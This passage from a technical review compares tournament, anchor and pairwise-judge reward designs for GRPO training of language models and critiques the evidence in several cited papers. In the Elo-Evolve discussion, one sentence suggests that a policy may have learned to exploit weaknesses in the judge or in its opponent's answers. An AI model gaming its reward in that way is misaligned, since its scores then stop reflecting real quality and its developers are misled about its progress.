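Zhang and colleagues tried two other formats from sport. In double elimination, a rollout drops out after its second loss. Every rollout except the champion loses twice, so a group of eight needs 14 or 15 comparisons, about as many as seeded elimination. To keep the number that low, they drew the opening matches at random instead of seeding them.

In the Swiss system, every rollout plays in every round. Each round pairs rollouts with the same record, and there are about log₂ G rounds. Eight rollouts play three rounds of four matches, for 12 comparisons in total. The Buchholz score, the total number of wins by a rollout's past opponents, breaks ties.

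The Swiss system spreads its comparisons more evenly than a knockout. After three rounds with eight rollouts, one rollout has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none, whereas a knockout leaves four with no wins. The Swiss system should therefore suit GRPO better, because GRPO also learns from the lower half of the group.

### Do the differences between designs exceed the noise?

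The results did not favour the Swiss system. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each design, using groups of eight, and tested it on their own benchmark, Open-Travel, which has five kinds of travel task with 50 queries each. Two judge models compared each answer with a reference answer from a strong proprietary model, and the score is the percentage of non-tied comparisons that the trained model won. The last column below averages the scores for the four tasks other than Search, which asks for places near a given location.

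| Design | Comparisons | Mean of five tasks | Search | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Anchor comparisons only | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |

The paper concludes that seeded elimination nearly matches the round-robin with far fewer comparisons. But almost all of the variation between the five designs comes from the Search task. On the other four tasks, the designs average between 23.2 and 24.6, and seeded elimination comes last. Ranking the rollouts by their anchor comparisons alone does as well on those four tasks as the full round-robin.

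The 0.4-point gap between the top two designs is far too small to show that one is better. If each query gave one independent win or loss, the choice of queries alone would give each mean a standard error of about 2.8 points. Averaging over two judges and several criteria reduces that somewhat. The differences on Search are too large to attribute to the choice of queries, but the table has only one result per design, so it can't show how much results vary between training runs.

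A comparison across papers suggests that the Search score could differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with ArenaRL without preliminary fine-tuning, and its Search score peaked at 71 after 160 steps. *ArenaFlow* trained the same model the same way and reported a Search score of 47.0 after 120 steps. The extra steps and the use of a peak score may explain part of this 24-point gap, but it is about as large as the gap between the best and worst designs in the table.

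The experiment also can't separate the effect of the bracket format from the effect of seeding, because the seeded bracket was single elimination and the randomly drawn one was double elimination. A single-elimination bracket with a random draw would have shown how much seeding helps. Another useful test, which requires no training, would be to run every design on the same groups and measure how closely each ranking matches the round-robin's.

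A better argument for brackets is that they make larger groups practical. Seeded elimination with 16 rollouts takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round-robin with eight. Its mean score was 41.8, against 32.5 with eight rollouts and 20.8 with two. The gain from eight to 16 is almost twice the spread of the whole table. However, the policy also has to generate twice as many rollouts, so the two runs did not use the same amount of compute.

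### Using the bracket to reward single steps

*ArenaFlow* keeps ArenaRL's seeded bracket and rank-based reward but gives extra weight to the steps that decided a match. In each comparison, the judge also names the steps that won it. A step's advantage is then

A_i + max(A_i, 0) × g

where A_i is the rollout's ordinary advantage and g is the step's credit, from 0 to 1. A decisive step in a well-ranked rollout can thus get up to twice the usual advantage. Steps that decided later rounds earn more credit, because the opponents there had already won matches.

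Depth, however, shifts weight only within the four of 16 rollouts that won at least two matches. The program divides each step's credit by the highest credit in the same rollout, so a rollout that won only its first match still has steps with full credit.

Replacing the depth weights with equal ones lowered the Open-Travel score from 55.4 to 51.1. The weights also feed a library of reusable strategies, so this test does not isolate their effect on the steps. The extra components raise the number of judge calls only from 240 to 248 per step for eight groups.

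### Repeated shuffled tournaments

Repeating a random draw can also make it fairer. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs M knockouts on the same group and shuffles the rollouts before every round. A rollout earns one point for each match it wins. The program adds up each rollout's points over all M tournaments, then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A rollout in the required format gets one more point.

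This takes M(G − 1) comparisons, so it is cheaper than a round-robin only if M is less than G/2. With eight rollouts, three tournaments take 21 comparisons instead of 28, and four tournaments save nothing. The savings grow with the group:

| Design | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 192 |
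| Three shuffled knockouts | 21 | 45 | 189 |

Making fewer calls may not reduce the running time proportionately, because each round of a knockout has to wait for the previous one, while all the comparisons in a round-robin can run at once. The M tournaments can still run in parallel because they don't depend on each other.

Yang and colleagues report 67.8 hours of training with three tournaments and 88.6 hours with all pairs. But four tournaments, which use the same 28 calls as all pairs, took only 73.1 hours, so going from 28 calls to 21 accounts for about five of the 20.8 hours saved. Pointwise runs, listed at eight calls per prompt, averaged 11.5 hours, while a single tournament took 59.7 hours with seven calls. Something other than the number of calls must explain most of these differences. The policies trained by comparison may have written longer reports or searched more, but Yang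 and colleagues do not say whether they did.

Repeating a knockout also doesn't turn it into a round-robin. If the judge always prefers the better rollout, the best of eight wins every tournament and scores three points each time. The second best meets the best in the first round with probability 1/7, in the semi-final with probability 2/7 and in the final with probability 4/7, so it averages 1.43 points. Calculating the other averages the same way gives the advantages that the method approaches as M grows.

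Yang and colleagues also test a version in which the judge sees four rollouts at a time and picks two winners, until two rollouts remain. The table also includes the limit for this version.

| True place | Round-robin | Knockouts in pairs | Knockouts in fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.53 | +2.32 | +1.62 |
| 2 | +1.09 | +0.61 | +1.62 |
| 3 | +0.65 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| 4 | +0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
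| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

Knockouts in pairs strongly favour the single best rollout, while knockouts in fours favour the best two equally. Both separate the weaker rollouts less than a round-robin does. Differences in results between these methods may therefore come from how they distribute reward across rollouts as well as the number of judge calls.

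A real judge's verdicts don't always follow a single ranking. The paper reports scores from one group with M = 2 tournaments, where the highest total was three points. The champion of each tournament earns three points, so the two tournaments had different champions, and each must have lost its first match in the other tournament. Under a single ranking, one rollout would have won both and earned six points. Position bias is one possible cause, because the judge compares each pairing only once, in shuffled order.

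### Do more repeats or larger comparison groups help?

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search, sampling eight rollouts per prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the rollouts and also scored the trained policies on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of research tasks. The table gives the overall score at two points in training. A knockout in groups of four takes only three judge calls, but each call contains four reports.

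| Design | M | Calls per prompt | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | – | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Pairs | 1 | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Pairs | 2 | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Pairs | 3 | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Pairs | 4 | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Pairs | 8 | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Fours | 1 | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Fours | 2 | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Fours | 3 | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
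| Fours | 4 | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Fours | 8 | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The paper highlights the setting that runs three tournaments and compares responses in pairs. This setting used a quarter fewer judge calls than the all-pairs reward and scored 6.03 points higher at step 600, but 2.76 points lower at step 1,100. When responses were compared in fours, running eight tournaments gave the lowest score at step 600 and the highest at step 1,100.

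The paper suggests that the best design changes as training proceeds. Early on, the rollouts differ widely, and matches between pairs quickly eliminate the weak ones. Later, the rollouts are closer in quality, and keeping two winners from each group of four gives a gentler signal. This might explain a difference between pairs and groups of four, but it doesn't explain why, with groups of four, running three tournaments does worse than running either two or four. Extra tournaments average out the luck of the draw, so their effect should be fairly smooth.

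Differences between training runs are a simpler explanation. Each score in the table comes from a single run, and the ten tournament scores at step 600 have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Even if M and the format made no difference, the best of ten such runs would be expected to score about six points above their average of 47.1, and the actual best scored 5.1 points above it.

Averaging over the five values of M gives a fairer comparison with the all-pairs reward. At step 600, tournaments in pairs averaged 47.8 and tournaments in fours 46.5, compared with 46.3 for all pairs. At step 1,100, tournaments in pairs averaged 52.0 and tournaments in fours 51.6, compared with 50.6 for all pairs. The tournaments scored about one point higher on average, though the all-pairs figures also come from a single run.

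There is some evidence of a larger advantage for tournaments. When a different model, Qwen3-30B, scored the step-600 policies, tournament runs with M from 1 to 4 got between 38.6 and 43.1, and the all-pairs run got 35.5. Repeating this evaluation three times gave almost identical results, but that only measures noise in the scoring, not in the training. The advantage disappeared on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, where the all-pairs policy scored 51.69, ahead of three of the four policies trained with knockouts in pairs.

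More repeats may still help in some settings. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter policy and knockouts in groups of four, the score at step 600 rose steadily from 42.05 with one tournament to 45.86 with four. But by step 1,100, the runs with two, three and four tournaments scored within a point of each other, two to three points above the run with one. In the main experiment, which used pairs, eight tournaments reached 55.34 at step 1,600, while a single tournament reached 51.91 after the third epoch with an eighth of the judge calls.

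## Can comparison with a few anchors replace the full tournament?

Seeded elimination starts by comparing every rollout with one anchor. Several methods skip the later rounds, comparing each rollout with one or a few chosen answers and turning the results directly into rewards. The number of judge calls then grows in proportion to the group size, and no comparison has to wait for an earlier round.

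### What a single comparison can tell

If the judge always picks a winner, one anchor sorts the rollouts into two levels, with a reward of 1 for those that beat it and 0 for the rest. If k of the G rollouts win, GRPO gives each winner an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each loser −√(k/(G − k)).

| Rollouts that beat the anchor | Advantage of each winner | Advantage of each loser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
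| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

All the rollouts that beat the anchor get the same advantage, however much they differ in quality. Only a few good rollouts beat a strong anchor, and only a few bad ones lose to a weak anchor. If the anchor is so strong or so weak that every rollout gets the same result, the group produces no update.

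Once the policy is much better than its anchor, all eight rollouts will often get the same result against it. If each rollout independently beats the anchor with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1 per cent at p = 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.8, 43 per cent at 0.9 and 66 per cent at 0.95.

### Anchors from the same group

One way to keep the anchor close to the policy's level is to pick one of the rollouts. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, do this in an algorithm for training creative writing called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). The program picks a reference at random from the group, and the judge scores each of the other rollouts against it. The reward is

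R_i = +1 if rollout i scores higher than the reference in every vote, and −1 otherwise

BRPO uses R_i directly as the advantage, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. With one vote per pair, a group of eight needs seven judge calls, a quarter of the round-robin's 28.

If the judge always picks a winner, the average of R_i over all possible references is the rollout's win rate, rescaled and shifted by a small constant. BRPO therefore has the same target as a round-robin but much more noise, since each step uses only one opponent. Jia and colleagues argue that BRPO needs no normalisation because the advantages average zero. The average is zero only if wins and losses are equally common, but BRPO counts ties and split votes as −1, which pulls it below zero. They leave open whether split votes should count as 0 instead.

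In a single group, the average can be far from zero. If the reference is the best rollout, every advantage is −1. BRPO therefore discards a group if the absolute value of its average R_i exceeds 0.6. In a group of 16, this keeps only groups with 4 to 12 winners. If the verdicts followed a strict ranking, the reference would have to rank between fifth and thirteenth, and the filter would discard 7 groups in 16. A noisy judge produces fewer lopsided results, so the real share of discarded groups may be lower. Discarding a group saves no computation, because the policy has already generated the rollouts and the judge has compared them.

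Using one comparison per rollout also makes the reward more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. On two sets of Chinese writing pairs, the judge in *Writing-Zero* picked the preferred answer 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of the time. Taking eight votes per pair raised its accuracy only to 59.2 and 57.6 per cent. A round-robin averages such errors over all the rollout's opponents, while in BRPO one wrong verdict reverses the rollout's advantage.

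Aggarwal and colleagues describe pivot scoring, a version that keeps more information. It also picks one rollout at random, the pivot, and compares the others with it. As in their round-robin, the judge scores both answers and sees each pair in both orders, so a group of n rollouts takes 2(n − 1) calls. For eight rollouts, that is 14 calls instead of the round-robin's 56. Each of the other rollouts gets the average of its two scores, and the pivot gets the average of all its scores.

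The scores preserve differences among the rollouts that beat the pivot, but every reward except the pivot's now averages two scores instead of 14. If the errors in the scores are independent, the error in those rewards is √7 (about 2.6) times as large.

The pivot's reward is also on a slightly different scale, because the pivot is compared with every other rollout while the others are compared only with the pivot. Suppose four rollouts have qualities of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the judge gives each answer 5 points plus half its lead over the other answer. If the best rollout is the pivot, the rewards are 7, 4, 3 and 2. The gap between first and second is three times the gap between second and third, although the true gaps are equal. Comparing all pairs would give evenly spaced rewards of 7, 5.67, 4.33 and 3. In general, using a pivot moves the pivot's own reward away from the group's average.

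Giving the pivot its own reward prevents the whole group from receiving equal rewards when the judge is consistent, because the pivot scores above the others if it is the best rollout and below them if it is the worst. In BRPO, the rewards can all be equal when the best rollout is the reference.

### Fixed answers from a reference policy

More anchors allow more levels of reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, generate several anchors for each prompt before training, using a reference policy that doesn't change. A rollout's reward is

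r_i = 0.1 × the number of anchors it beats

With n anchors, the reward has n + 1 possible levels and takes G × n calls. The paper presents this as a way to use fewer calls than the round-robin, but that is true only if n is less than (G − 1)/2, so a group of eight can have at most three anchors.

| Design, one verdict per pair | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout as anchor | 7 | 15 | 63 |
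| One outside anchor | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Three outside anchors | 24 | 48 | 192 |
| Eight outside anchors | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

The main experiments used eight rollouts and eight anchors, which takes 64 judge calls, more than twice as many as a round-robin. Even so, training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 with a round-robin. One possible reason is that the judge can compare a rollout with stored anchors as soon as the policy finishes it, whereas a round-robin comparison can't start until both rollouts are finished.

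The anchors also produced slightly better policies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried six combinations of policy, judge size and whether the policy reasons before answering. In all six, policies trained with anchors averaged 0.5 to 2.3 points higher across five benchmarks than those trained with a plain round-robin. These results suggest that eight fixed anchors can replace the rest of the group as opponents, but not that doing so reduces the amount of judging. Performance improved as the number of anchors increased, and the gains were already substantial at 8 and 16. At 256 it levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because many of the anchors were nearly identical.

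Another experiment in the paper suggests that comparing a rollout with different opponents works better than repeating the vote against one. The baseline compared each rollout with a single answer that the current policy wrote by greedy decoding, and repeated the votes to match the number of judge calls used with eight anchors. It scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.1 on WildBench, another benchmark of user requests, while the eight-anchor method scored 35.8 and 56.8. The anchors also came from a different source, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their number.

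The factor of 0.1 matters only because policies that reason before answering also get one point for using the required format. Beating all eight anchors adds 0.8, so a badly formatted answer can never outrank a correctly formatted one. In a related test with round-robin win counts, performance declined when the factor rose above 1. The paper attributes this to amplified noise, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor shared by all the rewards. If the reward in that test also included the format point, performance more likely declined because large win counts outweighed it.

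### Should the anchors stay fixed?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that anchors from the current policy make training less stable. As the policy improves, so do its anchors, and the same answer earns a lower reward. This matters less in GRPO because all the rollouts in a group are compared with the same anchors. Stronger anchors lower rewards across the whole group, and subtracting the group mean removes much of that drop.

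Jia and colleagues raise the opposite concern. They considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the reference, but rejected the idea because the policy soon improves so much that nearly every rollout would beat a fixed anchor. Neither paper reports a run that changes only the source of the anchors, so we can't tell from their results which problem is worse.

*Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) keeps the anchors fixed but chooses them to cover a range of quality. It collects and ranks a small set of reference answers before training. The judge compares each rollout with every reference, and the rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With K references, a group of G rollouts takes G × K judge calls. Weak references can separate the rollouts early in training and strong ones later, but at any given time many calls may have predictable results.

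Since the references are already ranked, the judge wouldn't need to compare each rollout with all of them. It could start with the middle reference, then move up if the rollout wins and down if it loses. Three comparisons would place a rollout among seven references, so eight rollouts would take 24 calls instead of 56. But one early mistake would send the search into the wrong half, while comparing against every reference limits the effect of each mistake to one-seventh of the reward.

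Stored answers can also come from an existing dataset. *RankBuffer* (2026) tested the *RRC* method with seven answers per query from the Nectar dataset. With fixed anchors of either kind, unlike with win rates within the group, the average reward rises as the policy improves, so developers can use it to track progress on the training prompts.

### Opponents that change with the policy

In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) use one outside opponent per prompt but change the opponent as training proceeds. Three other language models write answers to all the training prompts in advance. For each prompt, the program selects one of these models, and the judge compares every rollout with that model's stored answer, so eight rollouts take eight judge calls. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0.

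The selection depends on Elo ratings, in which a difference of 400 points means that the stronger side should win ten times as often as it loses. The policy's rating R rises when it wins more often than the ratings predict and falls when it wins less often. The program selects opponent M with a probability proportional to

exp(−|R − R_M|/T)

where R_M is the opponent's rating and T sets how strongly the program prefers close matches. The policy started at 1,350, and its opponents were Qwen2.5-14B at 1,400, Qwen2.5-32B at 1,700 and Qwen3-8B at 2,000. With T = 200, the formula initially selects them about 79, 18 and 4 per cent of the time.

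Zhao and colleagues also trained separate policies against single opponents. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 after 500 steps. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer long answers.

| Opponent during training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.35 | 33.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.64 | 35.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.20 | 35.84 |
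| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.18 | 35.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.46 | 34.26 |
| All three, selected by rating | 51.18 | 38.03 |

The plain win rates fit the theory that an opponent should be neither too weak nor too strong. The smallest model helped least, and the one with the highest rating helped less than the two in the middle. However, the length-controlled results hardly differ between the single opponents, and the weakest does as well as the others.

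The low plain win rate after training against Qwen2.5-1.5B may reflect length more than a lack of useful comparisons. A rollout gets no reward if it is over 300 words longer than the opponent's answer, so an opponent that writes short answers also keeps the policy's answers short. Selecting opponents by rating gave the best length-controlled result, 2.19 points above the best single opponent, but each result comes from one training run.

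Selecting opponents too narrowly hurt performance. With T = 20, the program eventually used only Qwen3-8B, and the plain win rate fell from 50.8 to 43.6 by step 900. Zhao and colleagues say the opponent itself deteriorated, but that can't be right because its answers were stored before training. The declining scores they cite are those of a policy trained against Qwen3-8B, not of Qwen3-8B itself. The policy may instead have learned to exploit weaknesses in Qwen3-8B's answers or in the judge, which would be harder with more varied opponents.

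### A cheaper remedy for position bias

A shared anchor makes position bias easier to handle. In a round-robin, one rollout in each pair has to come first, so a bias towards the first answer can favour one rollout over another. With an anchor, the program can put the anchor first for all the rollouts in a group, or second for all of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model this way. The bias then affects every rollout in the group in the same direction, and the judge doesn't have to compare each pair twice.

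Keeping the anchor in the same position protects the ranking of the rollouts, but the judge's position bias still changes how hard the anchor is to beat. If the judge strongly favours the first answer and the anchor always comes first, all the rollouts may lose. Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead randomise the order for each comparison. The bias then helps some rollouts in a group but not others, which adds noise to the advantages.

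The *Beam* report also found that using the judge's confidence to get more than two levels didn't work well, and that clear verdicts trained the policy better. The confidence values were near the maximum even when the rollout was only slightly better than the anchor, or no better at all.

### When rollouts face different opponents

In all these designs, the rollouts in a group share the same anchors. *Reasoning Arena* gives different rollouts different anchors so that judging can begin while the policy is still generating. It uses the judge on mathematics problems where a program has marked every solution in the group correct or every solution incorrect. The judge compares the reasoning in these solutions, because the group would otherwise produce no update.

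As each rollout finishes, the judge compares it with the three earlier rollouts that have the highest, median and lowest win rates so far. The second rollout has only one possible opponent and the third has two, so a group of G takes 3G − 6 comparisons. A group of eight takes 18 comparisons, compared with 28 for a round-robin, and a group of 16 takes 42, compared with 120.

The number and strength of a rollout's opponents now depend on when it finishes and how it ranks at the time. A rollout that faces weak opponents can have a higher win rate than a better one that faces strong opponents. *Reasoning Arena* corrects for this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, in which rollout i has strength β_i and beats rollout j with probability σ(β_i − β_j), σ again being the logistic function. The program finds the strengths that minimise

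L(β) = −Σ [o_ij log σ(β_i − β_j) + (1 − o_ij) log σ(β_j − β_i)] + ½ Σ β_i²

The first sum covers every comparison twice, once from each side. It penalises strengths that make the actual verdicts unlikely. The second sum is a regularisation term that penalises strengths far from zero. Without it, a rollout that won all its comparisons would get an infinite strength, because a higher value would always fit the verdicts better.

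Setting the derivative to zero shows how the correction works:

β_i = 2 Σ_j [o_ij − σ(β_i − β_j)]

where the sum covers the opponents that i actually faced. Each strength is twice the total difference between the rollout's results and the results that the model predicts. Beating a weak opponent adds little, because the model already expected a win. Losing to a strong one costs little for the same reason.

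In a made-up group of four, A is the best rollout, followed by B, C and D. The judge always picks the better rollout but compares only four of the six pairs. A beats B and D, B beats D, and C beats D. The last column shows what the advantages would be if the judge had compared every pair.

| Rollout | Win rate | Advantage from win rate | Fitted strength | Advantage from strength | Advantage from all six pairs |
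|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | +0.90 | 0.83 | +1.14 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.09 | +0.45 |
| C | 1.00 | +0.90 | 0.37 | +0.51 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.00 | −1.51 | −1.13 | −1.56 | −1.34 |

C and A have the same raw win rate, although C has beaten only the worst rollout. The fit lowers C's advantage from +0.90 to +0.51 and raises A's to +1.14. It also moves B closer to the average, because B's only loss was to the strongest rollout.

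But the fit still ranks C above B, and both have advantages with the wrong sign. No verdict shows that B is better than C, and of the two, only B has lost a comparison. Only another comparison, ideally between B and C, can correct this.

Simply counting wins minus losses would work nearly as well here. It gives A, B, C and D scores of 2, 0, 1 and −3, and advantages of +1.07, 0, +0.53 and −1.60. When each rollout has only a few comparisons, regularisation keeps the fitted strengths close together, so the fit behaves much like this count. The full model matters more when opponents differ widely in strength and there are enough verdicts to detect the differences.

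*Reasoning Arena* also tested a round-robin with ordinary win rates. The trained policy averaged 53.5 over six benchmarks with the round-robin and 53.9 with selected opponents and fitted strengths. The second method did better on four benchmarks but about three points worse on the other two, the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. With one result per method, these figures show no clear loss from skipping ten of the 28 comparisons. They also don't separate the effect of fitting strengths from the effect of selecting opponents.

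Most of the saving in judge calls came from judging fewer groups, since only about 43 to 45 per cent needed a judge. Averaged over all groups, the round-robin took 12.5 calls per group and the selected opponents took 7.7, slightly fewer than the eight calls of a pointwise judge. However, the average training step took 25 per cent longer with selected opponents than with the round-robin. According to the paper, the policy trained with selected opponents wrote long reasoning, which may have added more time than the reduced judging saved.

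### Avoiding pairwise calls during training

Developers can also use comparisons earlier, to train the judge. Song and colleagues train a pointwise judge on pairs in which people or models have marked one answer as better. The judge writes several separate evaluations of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one, and its reward comes from comparing the two sets. During policy training, the judge scores each rollout alone, so a group of eight takes eight calls.

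*Think Before You Score* (2026) uses the same arrangement to judge generated images, on the grounds that sparse or anchor-based comparisons take little compute but make an answer's reward depend on which opponents it faces. A pointwise judge avoids that problem, but it scores each rollout separately, so the scores may still bunch together if the rollouts differ by less than the pairs the judge was trained on.

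The remaining option is to show the judge the whole group at once. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a listwise judge that reads several rollouts together and scores each one. *RewardAnything* (2025) trained such a judge to score and rank a list of answers according to a written principle. The judge can then score a group in one call, comparing every rollout within the same set.

That call has to contain all the rollouts, which is difficult when each is a long report or an agent's full trajectory. Position bias is also harder to remove, because eight answers have 40,320 possible orders while a pair has two. Jia and colleagues limited their judge to two answers at a time because they found that additional answers could distract it and make its comparisons less accurate.

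## How does an answer's reward depend on the other answers in its group?

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage depends on the rest of its group even when a program supplies the reward. Suppose a program marks 16 solutions to a mathematics problem as right or wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a correct solution gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only correct one, but only 1 if seven others are also correct. The solution's reward is the same in both cases, but the group's mean and standard deviation differ.

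The rest of the group can change the size and sign of a rollout's advantage, but with pointwise scores it can't change the order of two rollouts, A and B. The gap between their advantages is (r_A − r_B)/σ, so if A has the higher score, it gets the higher advantage in every group that contains both. With win rates, the order can change from group to group because each rollout's reward depends on which others it is compared with.

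### How a third answer can reverse the order

Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.60, A to C with probability 0.55, and B to C with probability 0.95. In a group with only A and B, A has the higher expected win rate, 0.60 against 0.40. If C joins the group, the expected win rates become

w_A = (0.60 + 0.55)/2 = 0.575

w_B = (0.40 + 0.95)/2 = 0.675

w_C = (0.45 + 0.05)/2 = 0.25

B now has the highest reward, although A is the Condorcet winner. With these probabilities as soft verdicts, the advantages are +0.41 for A, +0.96 for B and −1.38 for C. With one win-or-lose verdict per pair, the result varies from group to group. B wins both of its comparisons 38 per cent of the time and has an average advantage of +0.43, while A wins both of its comparisons 33 per cent of the time and has an average advantage of +0.18.

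Such probabilities could arise if the answers are travel plans and C is a livelier rewrite of B that leaves out the hotel booking. The omission is obvious when the judge compares C with B, but the judge often overlooks it when comparing C with A because A is a different trip. B then earns a high reward largely because the group contains a defective copy of it.

The difference between the two win rates shows when this can happen:

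w_A − w_B = [P(A beats B) − P(B beats A) + Σ_x (P(A beats x) − P(B beats x))]/(G − 1)

where x runs over the other rollouts. In the example, A gains 0.20 from beating B and loses 0.40 on the comparisons with C. In a group of eight, six other rollouts contribute to the sum, so the direct comparison matters even less.

If the judge's probabilities follow a Bradley–Terry model, the order of two answers can't reverse except through noise in individual verdicts. The stronger answer has the better chance against every opponent, so every term in its sum is larger. Apart from noise, the order can reverse only if the judge's preferences don't fit on a single scale.

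Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to such a judge's verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the best fit ranks answers by their Borda scores if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly and each answer can have its own strength. In the example, the fit would also put B first. Fixed anchors prevent C from changing the order by joining the group, but the order then depends on which anchors the developer chose.

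Win rates lack a property that voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow's condition requires the ranking of A and B to depend only on how voters rank those two. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) describes a weaker condition, the independence of irrelevant defeats, which lets results against C affect the ranking of A and B but not a result between C and D.

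Win rates from a full round-robin meet the weaker condition. A verdict between C and D can change the standard deviation and so scale the advantages of A and B by the same factor, but it can't change which of the two ranks higher. Designs that skip comparisons can fail to meet even this condition. Suppose A has beaten only C, B has beaten only D, and the program fits strengths to the results. A then ranks above B if C beats D, and below B if D beats C.

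Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on the aim. If the policy should produce answers that usually beat its other answers, B should get the higher reward in this group. If the aim is to find the answer that no other answer beats, the higher reward goes to the wrong answer. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over winning particular head-to-head contests, and mention the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

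### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's reward also depends on how many copies of each answer are in the group. Suppose two copies of the same answer each win half of their comparisons with each other. The table shows how the expected win rates of A and B change with the make-up of the group.

| Group | Share of C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 0.575 | 0.675 |
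| A, B, C, C | 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| A, B, B, B, B, C | 1/6 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

A gets a higher reward than B when C makes up less than a fifth of the group, and a lower one when C makes up more. Because the policy generates the group, how often it produces C helps determine whether training favors A or B. A later section follows this example through training.

Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are common in generated text because a model tends to express the same few answers in many wordings. To correct for this when training reward models, they describe weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that answers in crowded regions get less weight. Applied to a group, this weighting would make the four copies of B count roughly as one, so B would rank above A again.

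It isn't clear that such weights would improve GRPO. Halpern and colleagues treat the number of copies as an accident of how the candidates were collected. In a GRPO group, that number reflects how often the policy gives the answer, so removing its effect changes the goal from beating the policy's typical answer to beating the distinct answers, each counted equally. The method's guarantee also depends on similar answers having similar chances of winning. An embedding model, which represents texts as points in space, may place a travel plan very close to a copy that lacks the hotel, but the judge can easily tell them apart.

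*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* uses a separate reward for variety. Its method, PPR-GDE, splits the group at random into pairs, so each answer has only one opponent. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. An answer that wins both times gets a positive reward, which is smaller if the answer is long, and its opponent gets a negative one. If the two verdicts disagree, PPR-GDE drops both answers from the update.

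The program also divides the group into subgroups and uses an embedding model to measure each rollout's distance from the centre of its subgroup. The closest rollout gets a diversity reward of 0, the farthest gets 1, and the rest fall in between. The total reward is

s_i = R_i(pair) + λ × R_i(diversity)

where λ sets the weight of diversity. In a subgroup with three near-identical answers and one different answer, the different one gets close to 1 and the copies get close to 0, whether or not the different one is any good.

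To avoid rewarding trivial differences, the program sets all diversity rewards in a subgroup to zero if the answers' distances from the subgroup's centre differ by less than a threshold. This rule is meant for subgroups whose answers are all alike, but it also applies to some varied ones. If two near-identical answers lie far from two other near-identical answers, all four are equally far from the centre, so none gets a diversity reward.

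In a role-playing test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the untrained model's answers formed an average of 3.28 clusters of meaning per prompt. Training with GRPO on pointwise scores reduced this to 1.98, while PPR-GDE, which combines pairwise comparisons with a diversity reward, reduced it to 2.27. Without the diversity reward, the pairwise method left only 1.84 clusters, so pairwise comparison alone did not preserve variety. Adding the diversity reward barely affected how well answers matched the character's style, but it lowered the score for basic answer quality from 2.81 to 2.60.

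The same diversity reward did more harm when combined with pointwise scores. The number of clusters rose to 7.67, but the style score fell to 4.22, against 4.88 for ordinary GRPO. The pointwise scores may have differed so little within a group that the diversity reward, which runs from 0 to 1, dominated the total.

### What a win rate estimates

The win rate is a noisy estimate of how well an answer does against the policy's other answers. Take one rollout, y. Its G − 1 opponents are independent samples from the policy π. Before the program draws an opponent, the chance that y will beat it is

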